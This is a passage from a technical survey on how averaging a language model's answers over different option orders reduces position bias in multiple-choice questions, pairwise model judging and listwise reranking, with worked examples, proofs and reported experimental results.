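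The geometric mean can't correct a position preference that depends on which option fills the slot, or on its neighbors. Suppose coming first multiplies the weight of p by 3 but the weight of q by 12. Based on content alone, the odds for p over q are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The geometric mean multiplies these odds by the square root of 3/12, which is one half, and the resulting odds of 0.75 make q the winner. The result is still order-invariant, but it no longer matches the content weights. No one could detect the distortion from the averaged answer alone, because it would look the same if the model preferred q for its content.

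Real models' slot preferences are not purely multiplicative. If they were, reversing the list would never change a geometric mean over the rotations. But when Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on two tasks with 20 options, reversal changed 13.8% of the averaged answers on one task and 18.3% on the other.

With the geometric mean, a very low probability under one order can also outweigh high probabilities under the others. Suppose p gets 0.9 under three rotations and 0.0001 under the fourth, and q gets the rest. The arithmetic mean for p is 0.675 and p wins the vote by three to one, but the geometric mean gives q 0.66 after normalization. A probability of zero under any order eliminates an option. On question 3 of the earlier invented table, q and s each had zero probability under one rotation, so the geometric mean would give p a probability of 1, where the arithmetic mean gave it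 0.5. Zeros are a practical problem when the probabilities come from sampled text. Zheng and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's probabilities from 100 answers, and any option that never came up in such a sample would have an estimate of zero.

A majority vote needs only the chosen letters, and no single order can dominate it, but it ignores how strongly the model favored each choice. In the two-option example, the vote ties at one each, although p won its order by more than q won the other. Any content weights between 0.25 and 0.75 would produce the same tie, because the multiplier of 3 then makes the option in the favored position win in both orders.

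Averaging is possible even when a model returns only text, provided its answers are sampled. Sampling answers under random orders, as Liusie and colleagues do, would give p 57.6% of the time in the two-option example, matching the arithmetic mean. If the model instead always returned its most probable answer, p would come up half the time, as in the vote.

### Log loss improves, but accuracy may not

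*Log loss* scores a probability forecast by −ln P(y), where y is the correct option. It is zero if the model gave the correct option a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The function −ln is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality says that the value at an average is at most the average of the values. Over any set of n orders,

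$$-\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{\sigma}P(y\mid x,\sigma)\Big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{\sigma}-\ln P(y\mid x,\sigma)$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged distribution, and the right side is the expected loss from asking once, in an order drawn at random from the same set. The inequality holds for every question, so it also holds for the mean over a benchmark. Lyle and colleagues prove the result for convex losses in general and recommend averaging when a model is in use, even if its training included transformed examples.

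The geometric mean has a similar guarantee. Before rescaling, its values add up to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers the probability of the correct option. In the two-option example, they add up to 0.870, so rescaling lowers the loss by −ln 0.870, or 0.139, whichever option is correct.

| Log loss | If p is correct | If q is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, expected | 0.650 | 1.055 |
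| Arithmetic mean | 0.552 | 0.857 |
| Geometric mean | 0.511 | 0.916 |

Both means do better than the random order in each column, but neither is always better than the other. Recovering the content weights exactly helps only to the extent that they are correct.

The comparison is with a random order, so a particular order can still do better than averaging. If p is correct and comes first, the loss from that order is 0.201, well below either mean. A model could therefore score better in a benchmark's published order than after averaging if the correct answers are often in the position it is biased toward. Lyle and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged, which here means that the correct option is equally likely to be in any position.

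Averaging also makes the model look less certain. The top option in each order has a probability of 0.818 in one and 0.667 in the other, an average of 0.742, but the top option after taking the arithmetic mean has a probability of only 0.576. The top probability of an arithmetic mean cannot exceed the average of the top probabilities. Zheng and colleagues saw this flattening in practice when they averaged over rotations. Software that accepts answers only above a set confidence level would need a new threshold.

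Jensen's inequality doesn't extend to accuracy, because scoring an answer as right or wrong is not a convex loss. The score jumps from 0 to 1 as the correct option overtakes its rivals. In the two-option example, the model is right half the time under a single random order, whichever option is correct. After averaging, it always chooses p, so it is right only when p is correct. Over 100 such questions, the model would get 50 right on average with a random order for each. If p were correct on 60 of them, averaging would raise the score to 60, but if p were correct on only 45, averaging would lower it to 45.

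Averaging improves accuracy when the model's content preferences are good enough on the questions where order matters. This condition plausibly holds for a model that knows something about the subject, but it has to be tested empirically. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations corrected more answers than it spoiled. Lyle and colleagues prove that averaging can tighten a theoretical upper bound on the error rate for new data, but they note that a tighter bound does not establish a lower error rate.

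If a wrong option wins under every order, no way of combining the answers can correct the error. When q has a higher probability than p in each order, as on question 2 of the earlier table, q also has the higher arithmetic mean, the higher geometric mean and all the votes.

Averaging is certain to preserve an error only if the model makes the same error under every order. Suppose the correct option p gets probability 0.45 under both of two orders, while a wrong option q gets 0.55 under one and another wrong option s gets 0.55 under the other. The model is wrong both times, but the arithmetic means are 0.45 for p and 0.275 for each of the others, so averaging selects p. A vote would not select p because it was not the top answer under either order.

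These facts limit accuracy after averaging over a given set of orders. It can't fall below worst-order accuracy, because an option that wins under every order also wins the average, and it can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong option under every order. For the three invented questions, the limits are 1/3 and 2/3, and the arithmetic mean reaches 2/3 because it gives the correct answer to question 3.

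## Experiments on averaging in multiple-choice questions

In theory, averaging can raise or lower a model's accuracy, so its effect has to be measured. Three studies do this for open models on multiple-choice questions. All three read the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters.

### A bias score with two factors

Researchers often judge a remedy by a single score computed over all of a model's answers, such as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. With four options, this score is zero if the model picks each letter 25% of the time, and it grows as the answers become concentrated on some letters. Ok and colleagues prove that this pooled score equals the flip rate times the positional skew if each option appears in each position equally often.

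The proof takes a few lines. Under all K rotations, the answers to a question that never flips fall on each letter once, which gives each letter a share of 1/K. Now let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of answers at letter r among the questions that flip. The share of all answers at letter r is a weighted average of the two groups:

$$f(r)=(1-F)\,\frac1K+F\,g(r)$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

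$$f(r)-\frac1K=F\Big(g(r)-\frac1K\Big)$$

Each letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviation of f is F times that of g, which is the positional skew.

The proof requires no correct answers or assumptions about how the model works, but it requires balanced orders. If a study showed the option p only at A and B, a model that always chose p would seem to favour those letters. When Ok and colleagues replaced the rotations with four random orders, the product typically differed from the pooled score by about a sixth.

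Two very different models can have the same score. Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions under four rotations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 400 | 100 |
| Answers to those questions at A, B, C, D | 640, 320, 320, 320 | 340, 20, 20, 20 |
| Answers to the other questions, at each letter | 600 | 900 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 1,240, 920, 920, 920 | 1,240, 920, 920, 920 |
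| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.346 |
| Pooled score | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The totals are identical, so any statistic based on them is the same for both models. But X changes its answer on four times as many questions as Y. A model can be right in one order and wrong in another only on questions where its answer changes, so accuracy could differ between two rotations by up to 40 points for X and up to 10 for Y.

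In tests of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, had nearly the same pooled score as Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The large model had few flips but a strong lean, while the small one had many flips but a mild lean.

Across all the models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew's correlation with accuracy was only −0.33. The skew instead followed each model's preference for particular letters, which the researchers estimated on a separate 5% of the questions.

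### Combining an order with its reversal

The two factors can show what a remedy changes. Averaging over all K rotations would be a poor test, because it gives the same answer whichever rotation comes first, so the flip rate among rotations is zero by construction. Ok and colleagues tested a method proposed by Wei and colleagues that takes less computation. The model answers the question with the options in one order and then in the reverse order, and the method picks the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. This *reversal product* makes the same choice as a geometric mean over the two orders.

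They compared it with prior correction, which divides out one estimate of the model's letter preference, on benchmarks with at least three options.

| | No remedy | Prior correction | Reversal product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct option (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
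| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

The reversal product reduced the number of questions whose answers flipped with the option order by about a third, while prior correction barely reduced it, although the two remedies did about equally well on the accuracy gap. With the reversal product, 15.9% of questions stopped flipping and 0.9% started, compared with 3.5% and 2.7% for prior correction. Prior correction mostly changed which letters the unstable answers fell on, which explains why model rankings remained just as dependent on the order.

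The reversal product doesn't remove every letter preference. Reversing four options swaps the texts at A and D and the texts at B and C. The product therefore combines the model's preferences for A and D for each end option, and its preferences for B and C for each middle option. If the preference declines in equal steps from A to D on a logarithmic scale, the two combinations are equal and the preference cancels. If the model favors only A, the product still favors the two end options.

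To check this, Ok and colleagues added artificial letter preferences to the models' scores on MMLU questions. A preference that declined steadily from A to D changed none of the reversal product's answers, but the product did not cancel a preference for the outer letters. The models' own preferences were a mixture of the two kinds, and on average about half of their strength remained after the reversal. A geometric mean over all four rotations would cancel any fixed preference of this kind, but it would require twice as many model runs.

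Under the reversal product, the model's answer stopped flipping on about 16 of every 100 questions, and on roughly six of those it settled on a wrong option. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the model had already answered many of the 16 correctly under some orders, and it lost those occasional correct answers when it settled on a wrong option.

In nine out of ten cases where combining orders settled on a wrong option, that option had already been the model's single most frequent choice across the orders. In about two out of five cases, the model had been wrong under every rotation and had only switched between wrong options. A falling flip rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless accuracy rises with it.

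Testing only rotations also understates how often answers depend on option order. Where Ok and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four options, answers changed on 37.7% of questions among the rotations and on 47.2% among all orders. Researchers have to test orders other than rotations to measure how much sensitivity remains after averaging over rotations.

### Averaging over four rotations

*Bits or permutations?* reports such a test on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The models answered 300 questions from each of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. They saw each question with its options in the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of the reversed order. The researchers averaged the probabilities within each set of four.

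| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, mean of four | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 0.416 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 0.277 | 0.153 |

The flip rate here is the fraction of pairs in which the two answers differ. Before averaging, each pair contains the answers from one order in the original set and one in the reversed set. After averaging, it contains the two sets' averaged answers, so a flip rate of 0.193 means that reversing the list still changed the smaller model's averaged answer on 19.3% of questions.

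These flips remain because reversal, unlike rotation, changes which option follows which, so the two averages can have different winners.

Most of the accuracy gain came from adding a second order, which contributed 3.5 of the 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.2 of the 3.8 points for the larger one. But two rotations don't put every option in every position, so part of the letter preference remains.

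The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the majority vote had similar accuracy. The geometric mean left the fewest flips in all eight combinations of model and numerical precision where accuracy was still clearly above chance. This fits the theory, since only the geometric mean exactly cancels a fixed multiplicative preference.

Averaging also corrected much of the models' overconfidence. With a single option order, Qwen3-1.7B gave its chosen option a mean probability of 91% but was right only 67% of the time. After averaging over four orders, the mean probability was 80% and the accuracy was 71%. Averaging flattens the probabilities, which helped here but might make an already well-calibrated model underconfident.

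Measuring only accuracy would have missed some of the instability. Among pairs of option orders that produced different answers, both answers were wrong 34% of the time for the smaller model and 25% of the time for the larger one. Such changes have little effect on a benchmark score, but they could matter when software acts on the option the model chooses.

### Extra orders or more precise weights

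Someone who runs a model on their own computer can use its limited resources to run several passes or to keep the weights more precise. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, commonly stored in 16 bits each. Rounding them to fewer bits, called *quantization*, saves memory and reduces the computation each pass needs, but it can make the model less accurate.

*Bits or permutations?* compares the two choices by how much weight data the computer reads for each question, with one pass at 16 bits as the unit. One pass at b bits takes (b + 0.25)/16 units, where the extra quarter of a bit covers a scaling factor that each group of 64 weights shares. A 6-bit pass therefore takes 0.39 units, and two orders at 6 bits take 0.78.

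| Weights and number of orders | Cost | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 8 bits, one order | 0.52 | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, two orders | 0.53 | 40.4% | 64.8% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

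Reducing weights to 6 bits and using the savings to run more option orders improved scores. Two orders at 6 bits scored 4.1 and 3.2 points higher than one order at 16 bits and used fewer resources. Reducing weights to 4 bits to run more orders was not worthwhile. Two orders at 4 bits used about the same resources as one order at 8 bits but scored 8.3 and 2.1 points lower, and four orders at 4 bits only roughly matched one order at 16 bits.

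Averaging did recover a lot of accuracy in the damaged models. At 4 bits, Qwen3-0.6B answered A 78% of the time, regardless of which option was listed there. Averaging raised its accuracy by 12.6 points because each rotation put a different option at A, which largely canceled the preference. At 3 bits, both models performed close to random guessing, and averaging barely helped because they had no useful knowledge left to recover.

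The researchers recommend 6-bit weights for these two models, with up to four orders if the budget allows. They based this on a simulation that used the simplest rounding method. More advanced methods lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits, which could change the recommendation. The 6-bit versions also scored slightly higher than the 16-bit originals in a single order, which the researchers can't explain.

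The measure of how much weight data each pass reads is also rough. The experiment kept one large matrix, which handles the vocabulary, at 16 bits. If a pass reads all of this matrix, a 6-bit pass reads 0.55 times as much data as a 16-bit pass for the smaller model and 0.50 times as much for the larger one, so two orders at 6 bits require reading at least as much data as one order at 16 bits. But a computer that processes several orders together reads the weights only once, so the extra orders add almost nothing to this measure.

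### Reusing the question

Versions of a question that differ only in option order share most of their text, so a program can avoid processing that text repeatedly. The method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) relies on how common language models process text. For each token, the model computes internal numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the question comes before the options, its keys and values are the same for every option order.

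Their method processes the question once and caches its keys and values. It then processes all the option orderings together in a batch, each as a continuation of the cached question. The results are the same as from separate passes, apart from small rounding differences. The method must process any text after the options separately for each ordering.

With k orders, the share of tokens saved is

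$$\frac{(k-1)\,|Q|}{k\,(|Q|+|O|)}$$

where |Q| is the number of tokens in the question and any accompanying context, and |O| is the number in the options. Suppose the question has 60 tokens and the options have 40. Four separate passes process 400 tokens, but with the cache the model processes 60 + 4 × 40 = 220, a saving of 45%. That is still more than twice the 100 tokens of a single pass. With more orders, the saving approaches 60%, the question's share of the prompt. The method therefore helps most when a long document comes before a short list of options.

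Guda and colleagues tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions, using up to 24 option orders. The cache reduced token use by 36% to 55% and running time by 84% to 95%. Running the orders in a batch probably accounts for much of the larger reduction in time. One passage of the paper puts the token savings above 90%, but the paper's table doesn't support that figure.

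The paper calls the method majority voting, although it averages probabilities. On three of the four question sets, averaging raised accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 7.1 points. The exception was Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. The paper doesn't discuss this drop.

The reported gains on the fourth set, QASC, are much larger but hard to interpret. Phi-2's accuracy before averaging is 63.0% in one table and 15.8% in another. QASC questions also have eight options, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so averaging over 24 orders can't guarantee the same answer for every starting order.

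### Training a model to agree with itself

Guda and colleagues also trained the models to depend less on order, so that one pass would suffice. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The training shows the model each question with its options in up to 24 orders, and doesn't require the correct answers. For each option, it penalizes the squared difference between the log of the option's probability in one order and the log of its average probability over all the orders.

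A model could satisfy this objective by giving all options equal probability in every order. To discourage that, the researchers added a penalty on *entropy*, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Training on ARC-Challenge took about 143 seconds.

Averaged over models and question sets, the training reduced the variance of the probabilities across orders by 59%, and it reduced the flip rate between a list and its reversal by 52%. The individual results varied widely:

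| Model and questions | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC-Challenge | 20.0% | 18.7% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 51.7% | 13.7% | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, medical exam questions | 81.3% | 21.2% | 37.0% | 32.1% |

On the medical questions, the Llama model became much more consistent but less accurate. The reported results are again not fully reliable, because the paper's tables list the trained Phi-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge as both 55.9% and 75.5%.

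The entropy penalty didn't always work. After the Llama model was trained on telecommunications questions, the variance of its probabilities on QASC fell from 0.0046 to 0.0012. Yet reversing the options changed 99.5% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The model probably gave all eight options similar probabilities, so a slight preference for one letter was enough to decide nearly every answer. A model can therefore have a low variance even when its answers depend almost entirely on position.

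### Large models that reason before answering

The mathematical results in these studies don't depend on a model's size. The pooled score has the same two factors in any model, and the token formula holds for any model that processes text from left to right. Small open models are convenient for studying how averaging works because their letter probabilities are available and hardly vary between identical runs. The size of the gains is much less likely than the mathematical results to carry over to stronger models, because they make fewer errors that averaging could correct.

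Ok and colleagues also tested three closed OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, asking for a single letter. They compared two answers given with the same option order to two answers given with different orders.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers that changed in the same order | Answers that changed between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
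| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Sol gave the same answer in all four of these rotations on 96.4% of questions, so averaging them could change its accuracy by at most 3.6 points compared with any one rotation. For Sol and Terra, changing the order altered about as many answers as asking again. Combining several answers might still help them, but mainly by reducing random variation. Reordering had a clear additional effect only for Luna.

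Reasoning also affects averaging. A letter probability read immediately after the question reflects the model's uncertainty before any reasoning. After a long chain of reasoning, the letter mostly follows from the conclusion the chain reached, so its probability is little evidence of what another chain would have concluded. Averaging then requires a new chain for each order. Ok and colleagues had some models reason step by step, but they compared the remedies only on probabilities read without reasoning. The Qwen3 models in *Bits or permutations?* can also reason before answering, but the researchers left that mode off.

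Caching saves little in this setting. If each answer to the 100-token prompt above includes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, four orders take 8,400 tokens. Reusing the question saves 180 of them, or about 2%.

Hanna and Feng combined reasoning with averaging over rotations on ARC-Challenge. Averaging direct answers raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 77.2% to 80.6%, and reasoning before each answer raised the averaged accuracy to 88.4%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 89.4%, 90.9% and 93.0%. The two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, already scored about 95% with direct answers in one order and reached 96% to 97% with reasoning and averaging. They made too few errors on this benchmark to show how much averaging would help on questions that remain difficult even with reasoning.

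## Experiments on averaging in pairwise judging and ranking

A model judge reads a question and two answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. A reranker reads a list of texts, such as search results, and returns it in a new order. Averaging over orders works differently in these two tasks. Two answers have only two orders, so a judge can cover both in two passes, and the main difficulty is handling conflicting verdicts. A list of 20 texts has more than 10^18 orders, too many to run, and each pass returns a whole ranking, so the method also needs a way to average rankings.

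### Three ways to treat a disagreement

In the *two-order protocol*, a program asks a judge to compare two texts, then swaps them and asks again. For example, if a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions, X might win in both orders on 50, Y might win in both on 30, and the winner might change with the order on the other 20.

An evaluator can count those 20 questions as ties, worth half a win to each side, or discard them. If the judge's probabilities are available, the evaluator can also average them over the two orders, as with multiple-choice answers. Suppose X has the higher mean on 6 of the 20 questions and Y on 14.

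| Treatment of the 20 disagreements | X wins | Y wins | Ties | Win rate of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call them ties | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Average the probabilities | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% |
| Discard them | 50 | 30 | – | 62.5% |

Discarding always widens the leader's margin, here from 10 to 12.5 points above 50%, because it removes comparisons that the tie rule splits evenly. Averaging can move the win rate in either direction, here to anywhere from 50% to 70%, and can also change the winner. If X had won 42 of the 80 consistent comparisons and Y 38, X would lead with 52% under the tie rule and 52.5% after discarding, but lose with 48% after averaging.

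Asking once per question, in a random order, halves the number of calls. Each of the 20 disagreements then goes to X half the time, so the expected win rate is 60%, the same as when disagreements count as ties. The random order adds a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

### The MT-Bench study and recent judges

Later work usually credits the protocol to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who described it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They declared a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. They also mentioned placing the answers in random order as an option for large evaluations.

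The test of position bias used pairs of very similar answers, which GPT-3.5 produced by answering twice each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of these pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When their verdicts changed with the order, all three mostly favored the first answer. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its bias was toward the label "Assistant A", much like letter bias in multiple-choice questions.

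The study also shows how discarding can make a weak judge look better than it is. The researchers checked three judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models.

| Judge | Agreement with humans, disagreements as ties | Agreement, ties and disagreements dropped | Votes left, of about 3,060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
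| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would score 33% in one and 50% in the other. But GPT-4's lead over the other judges shrinks from about 10 points to 3 or 4 when the evaluation drops the comparisons where they gave no clear verdict. An evaluator who discards disagreements should therefore also report how many comparisons remain.

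These judges are obsolete, but the problem persists in some newer ones. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts order-driven verdicts on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries.

| Judge | Order-driven verdicts | First text both times | Second text both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

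All three leaned towards the second text, unlike the judges of 2023. But the direction isn't fixed for a given model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Prior correction would therefore need a new estimate for each task.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on responses that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the responses should reverse each verdict and leave ties unchanged, but on average 31.4% of verdicts failed this test. The best judge failed on 24.4%.

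Some of these failures would occur even without a swap, because repeated calls can give different answers, as they do on multiple-choice questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten runs of each comparison in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 82% of comparisons in one order and 76% in the other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5% in both orders.

Evaluators still use the 2023 rule of recording a win only when both orders agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with GPT-5.1 as its judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a benchmark whose judge gives verdicts on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The study combines the scores from both orders and takes the sign, so a strong preference for X in one order and a slight preference for Y in the other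 count as a win for X. This keeps some information about strength of preference even when the judge returns only text.

### Averaging before or after the verdict

Treating disagreements between the two orders as ties discards the strength of each preference. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much this reduces accuracy. Their judges chose between "first better", "tie" and "second better". One method took the most probable verdict in each order and combined the two, so that opposite verdicts became a tie. The other averaged the probabilities across the two orders before taking the most probable verdict. Picking the correct winner earned one point, and a tie earned half a point.

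The researchers used RewardBench, which has 2,985 response pairs in each of which one response is known to be better, and the MT-Bench pairs on which all human raters agreed. They ran each judge with and without a brief written explanation before the verdict.

| Judge | Written reasoning | RewardBench, verdicts first | RewardBench, average first | MT-Bench, verdicts first | MT-Bench, average first |
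|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 88.1% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | no | 89.3% | 90.3% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 56.7% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 52.4% | 66.1% | 53.4% | 70.9% |

Averaging first greatly improved the small Llama judge but hardly changed GPT-4o, which had fewer disagreements to resolve. The size of Llama's gain shows that its disagreements contained useful information. The two methods can differ only where the two orders gave different verdicts. If the tie rule earned half a point on each of those comparisons, a gain of 16.4 points means that averaging picked the better response on at least 66% of them, and more if the orders agreed on any pairs in the benchmark.

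Written reasoning changed the form of GPT-4o's position bias but barely changed its average size. In a version with no tie option, the average difference between its judgments in the two orders was about 0.09 on RewardBench, with or without reasoning. The average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. These two averages would be equal if every difference were 0 or 1. They are nearly equal with reasoning, so GPT-4o almost always either kept its verdict or reversed it completely. Without reasoning, more of the bias came from small shifts in probability, which averaging can handle better.

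Reasoning improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. In the same version, averaged over both orders, leaving out reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 87.3% to 85.9%. Llama did worse without reasoning on both benchmarks. But when the judges scored each response from 1 to 9 instead of naming a winner, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.1% to 76.8% without reasoning. These models date from 2024 and wrote short explanations, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

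When many comparisons feed a leaderboard, an evaluator can estimate the order effect along with the quality of each system. The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength s, and an extra term β can represent the advantage of coming first:

$$\ln\frac{P(X\text{ wins})}{P(Y\text{ wins})}=\begin{cases}s_X-s_Y+\beta & \text{if X comes first}\\ s_X-s_Y-\beta & \text{if Y comes first}\end{cases}$$

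The mean of the two lines is s_X − s_Y, so β cancels, just as a fixed slot preference cancels in the geometric mean. *DIAL* (2026) estimates order effects within a paired-comparison model of this family, so the evaluator doesn't have to declare ties. Modeling all the comparisons jointly also seems to help in general. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), Bradley-Terry rankings matched human ratings better than plain averages of pairwise probabilities did for most judges and criteria.

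### Permutation self-consistency for ranked lists

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended averaging to lists in *Found in the Middle*. Their method, *permutation self-consistency*, has three steps:

1. Shuffle the list several times, keeping the instructions the same.
2. Have the model rank each shuffled list.
3. Find the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the rankings the model returned.

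The distance is the *Kendall distance*, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings "p, q, r" and "q, r, p" differ on two pairs, p–q and p–r, so their distance is 2.

Suppose the true ranking is p, q, r, and the model ranks correctly except that it always moves the middle item of its input to the bottom. Three shuffles give these results:

| List in the prompt | Ranking returned | Distance from p, q, r |
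|---|---|---|
| q, p, r | q, r, p | 2 |
| p, q, r | p, r, q | 1 |
| p, r, q | p, q, r | 0 |

The total distance from (p, q, r) is 3. The totals for the other five rankings are 4 for (p, r, q) and (q, p, r), 5 for (q, r, p) and (r, p, q), and 6 for (r, q, p). The method therefore returns the true ranking, although the model got it right only once. Each item was in the middle once, and each pair came out in the right order two times out of three.

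An unlucky set of shuffles can still produce the wrong ranking. If p had been in the middle twice and r once, the model would have returned q, r, p twice and p, q, r once, and the closest ranking would be q, r, p. Pairwise majorities can also form a cycle. With the rankings p, q, r, then q, r, p, then r, p, q, two of the three put p above q, two put q above r, and two put r above p, and all three rankings have the same total distance. Finding the closest ranking is computationally hard for long lists, but Tang and colleagues note that fast exact and approximate algorithms exist.

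They prove that the result converges to the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every ranking the model returns puts at least one pair of items in the right order, that after shuffling this correct part is equally likely to involve any of the items, and that the remaining items fall in random order. Each pair is then wrong with a probability of at most ½ − δ, for some δ above zero. For m independent shuffles, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random events, gives

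$$P(\text{majority wrong on a pair})\le e^{-2m\delta^2}$$

For a pair that the model gets wrong 40% of the time, δ is 0.1, and the bound is 0.67 after 20 shuffles and 0.02 after 200. The guarantee is weak for the numbers of shuffles people use, although the actual error is usually smaller than the bound. The assumption that errors are random is a more serious limit. If a model puts r above q in most orders because of how r is worded, more shuffles make the wrong result more likely.

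Tang and colleagues tested the method with 20 shuffles on older models. It improved all seven models on three sorting tasks. When the models sorted arithmetic expressions by value, the method raised the correlation with the true order (100 is perfect) from 83.5 to 89.6 for GPT-4 and from 8.7 to 24.2 for Llama 2 7B. For search results, they used nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rewards relevant texts near the top of the first ten. GPT-4 reranked 20 passages from a strong search system, and the method raised its score from 73.2 to 76.9 on one set of queries and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another.

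The method improved results in 13 of the 16 combinations of model setup and query set. Two of the exceptions involved RankVicuna, a reranker whose training had already included shuffled lists. On average, five shuffles gave 67% of the gain from twenty. A simpler method, which scores each item by its position in each ranking and adds up the scores, achieved 93.5% of the gain, so the shuffling mattered much more than how the rankings were combined. Tang and colleagues also suggest using the method to clean up a teacher model's rankings before training another model on them.

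### Recent tests on recommendation lists

Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested a similar remedy in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. Three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters ranked 25 films or books for a user. The researchers used a Borda count to combine the rankings from three shuffled passes. This method gives each item points for its place in each ranking and sorts by the totals. They repeated the procedure from 20 starting orders.

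The average correlation between rankings from different starting orders rose in all six combinations of model and data, from 0.58–0.70 with one pass to 0.72–0.80 with three. The quality of the rankings barely changed. The nDCG score for the top five items, here on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in four combinations and fell in two, with changes ranging from −0.005 to +0.013.

In another method from the same study, the model picks the best item, that item is removed, the rest are reshuffled, and the process repeats. This method gave the steadiest rankings, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 between rankings from different starting orders, but it took 25 passes that have to run one after another. A method that corrects for an estimated position bias most often put a relevant item in the top five, but its correlations were below 0.13. Researchers who measure only relevance could therefore choose a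 method whose output depends almost entirely on the starting order.

These results are less encouraging than those from 2023, but they come from a different task, with small models and only three shuffles, so they don't show that the earlier gains on search results have disappeared.

### Whether a disagreement marks a close call

One objection to averaging is that a disagreement between orders is useful information. It may show that two texts are about equally good, which a method that always names a winner would hide.

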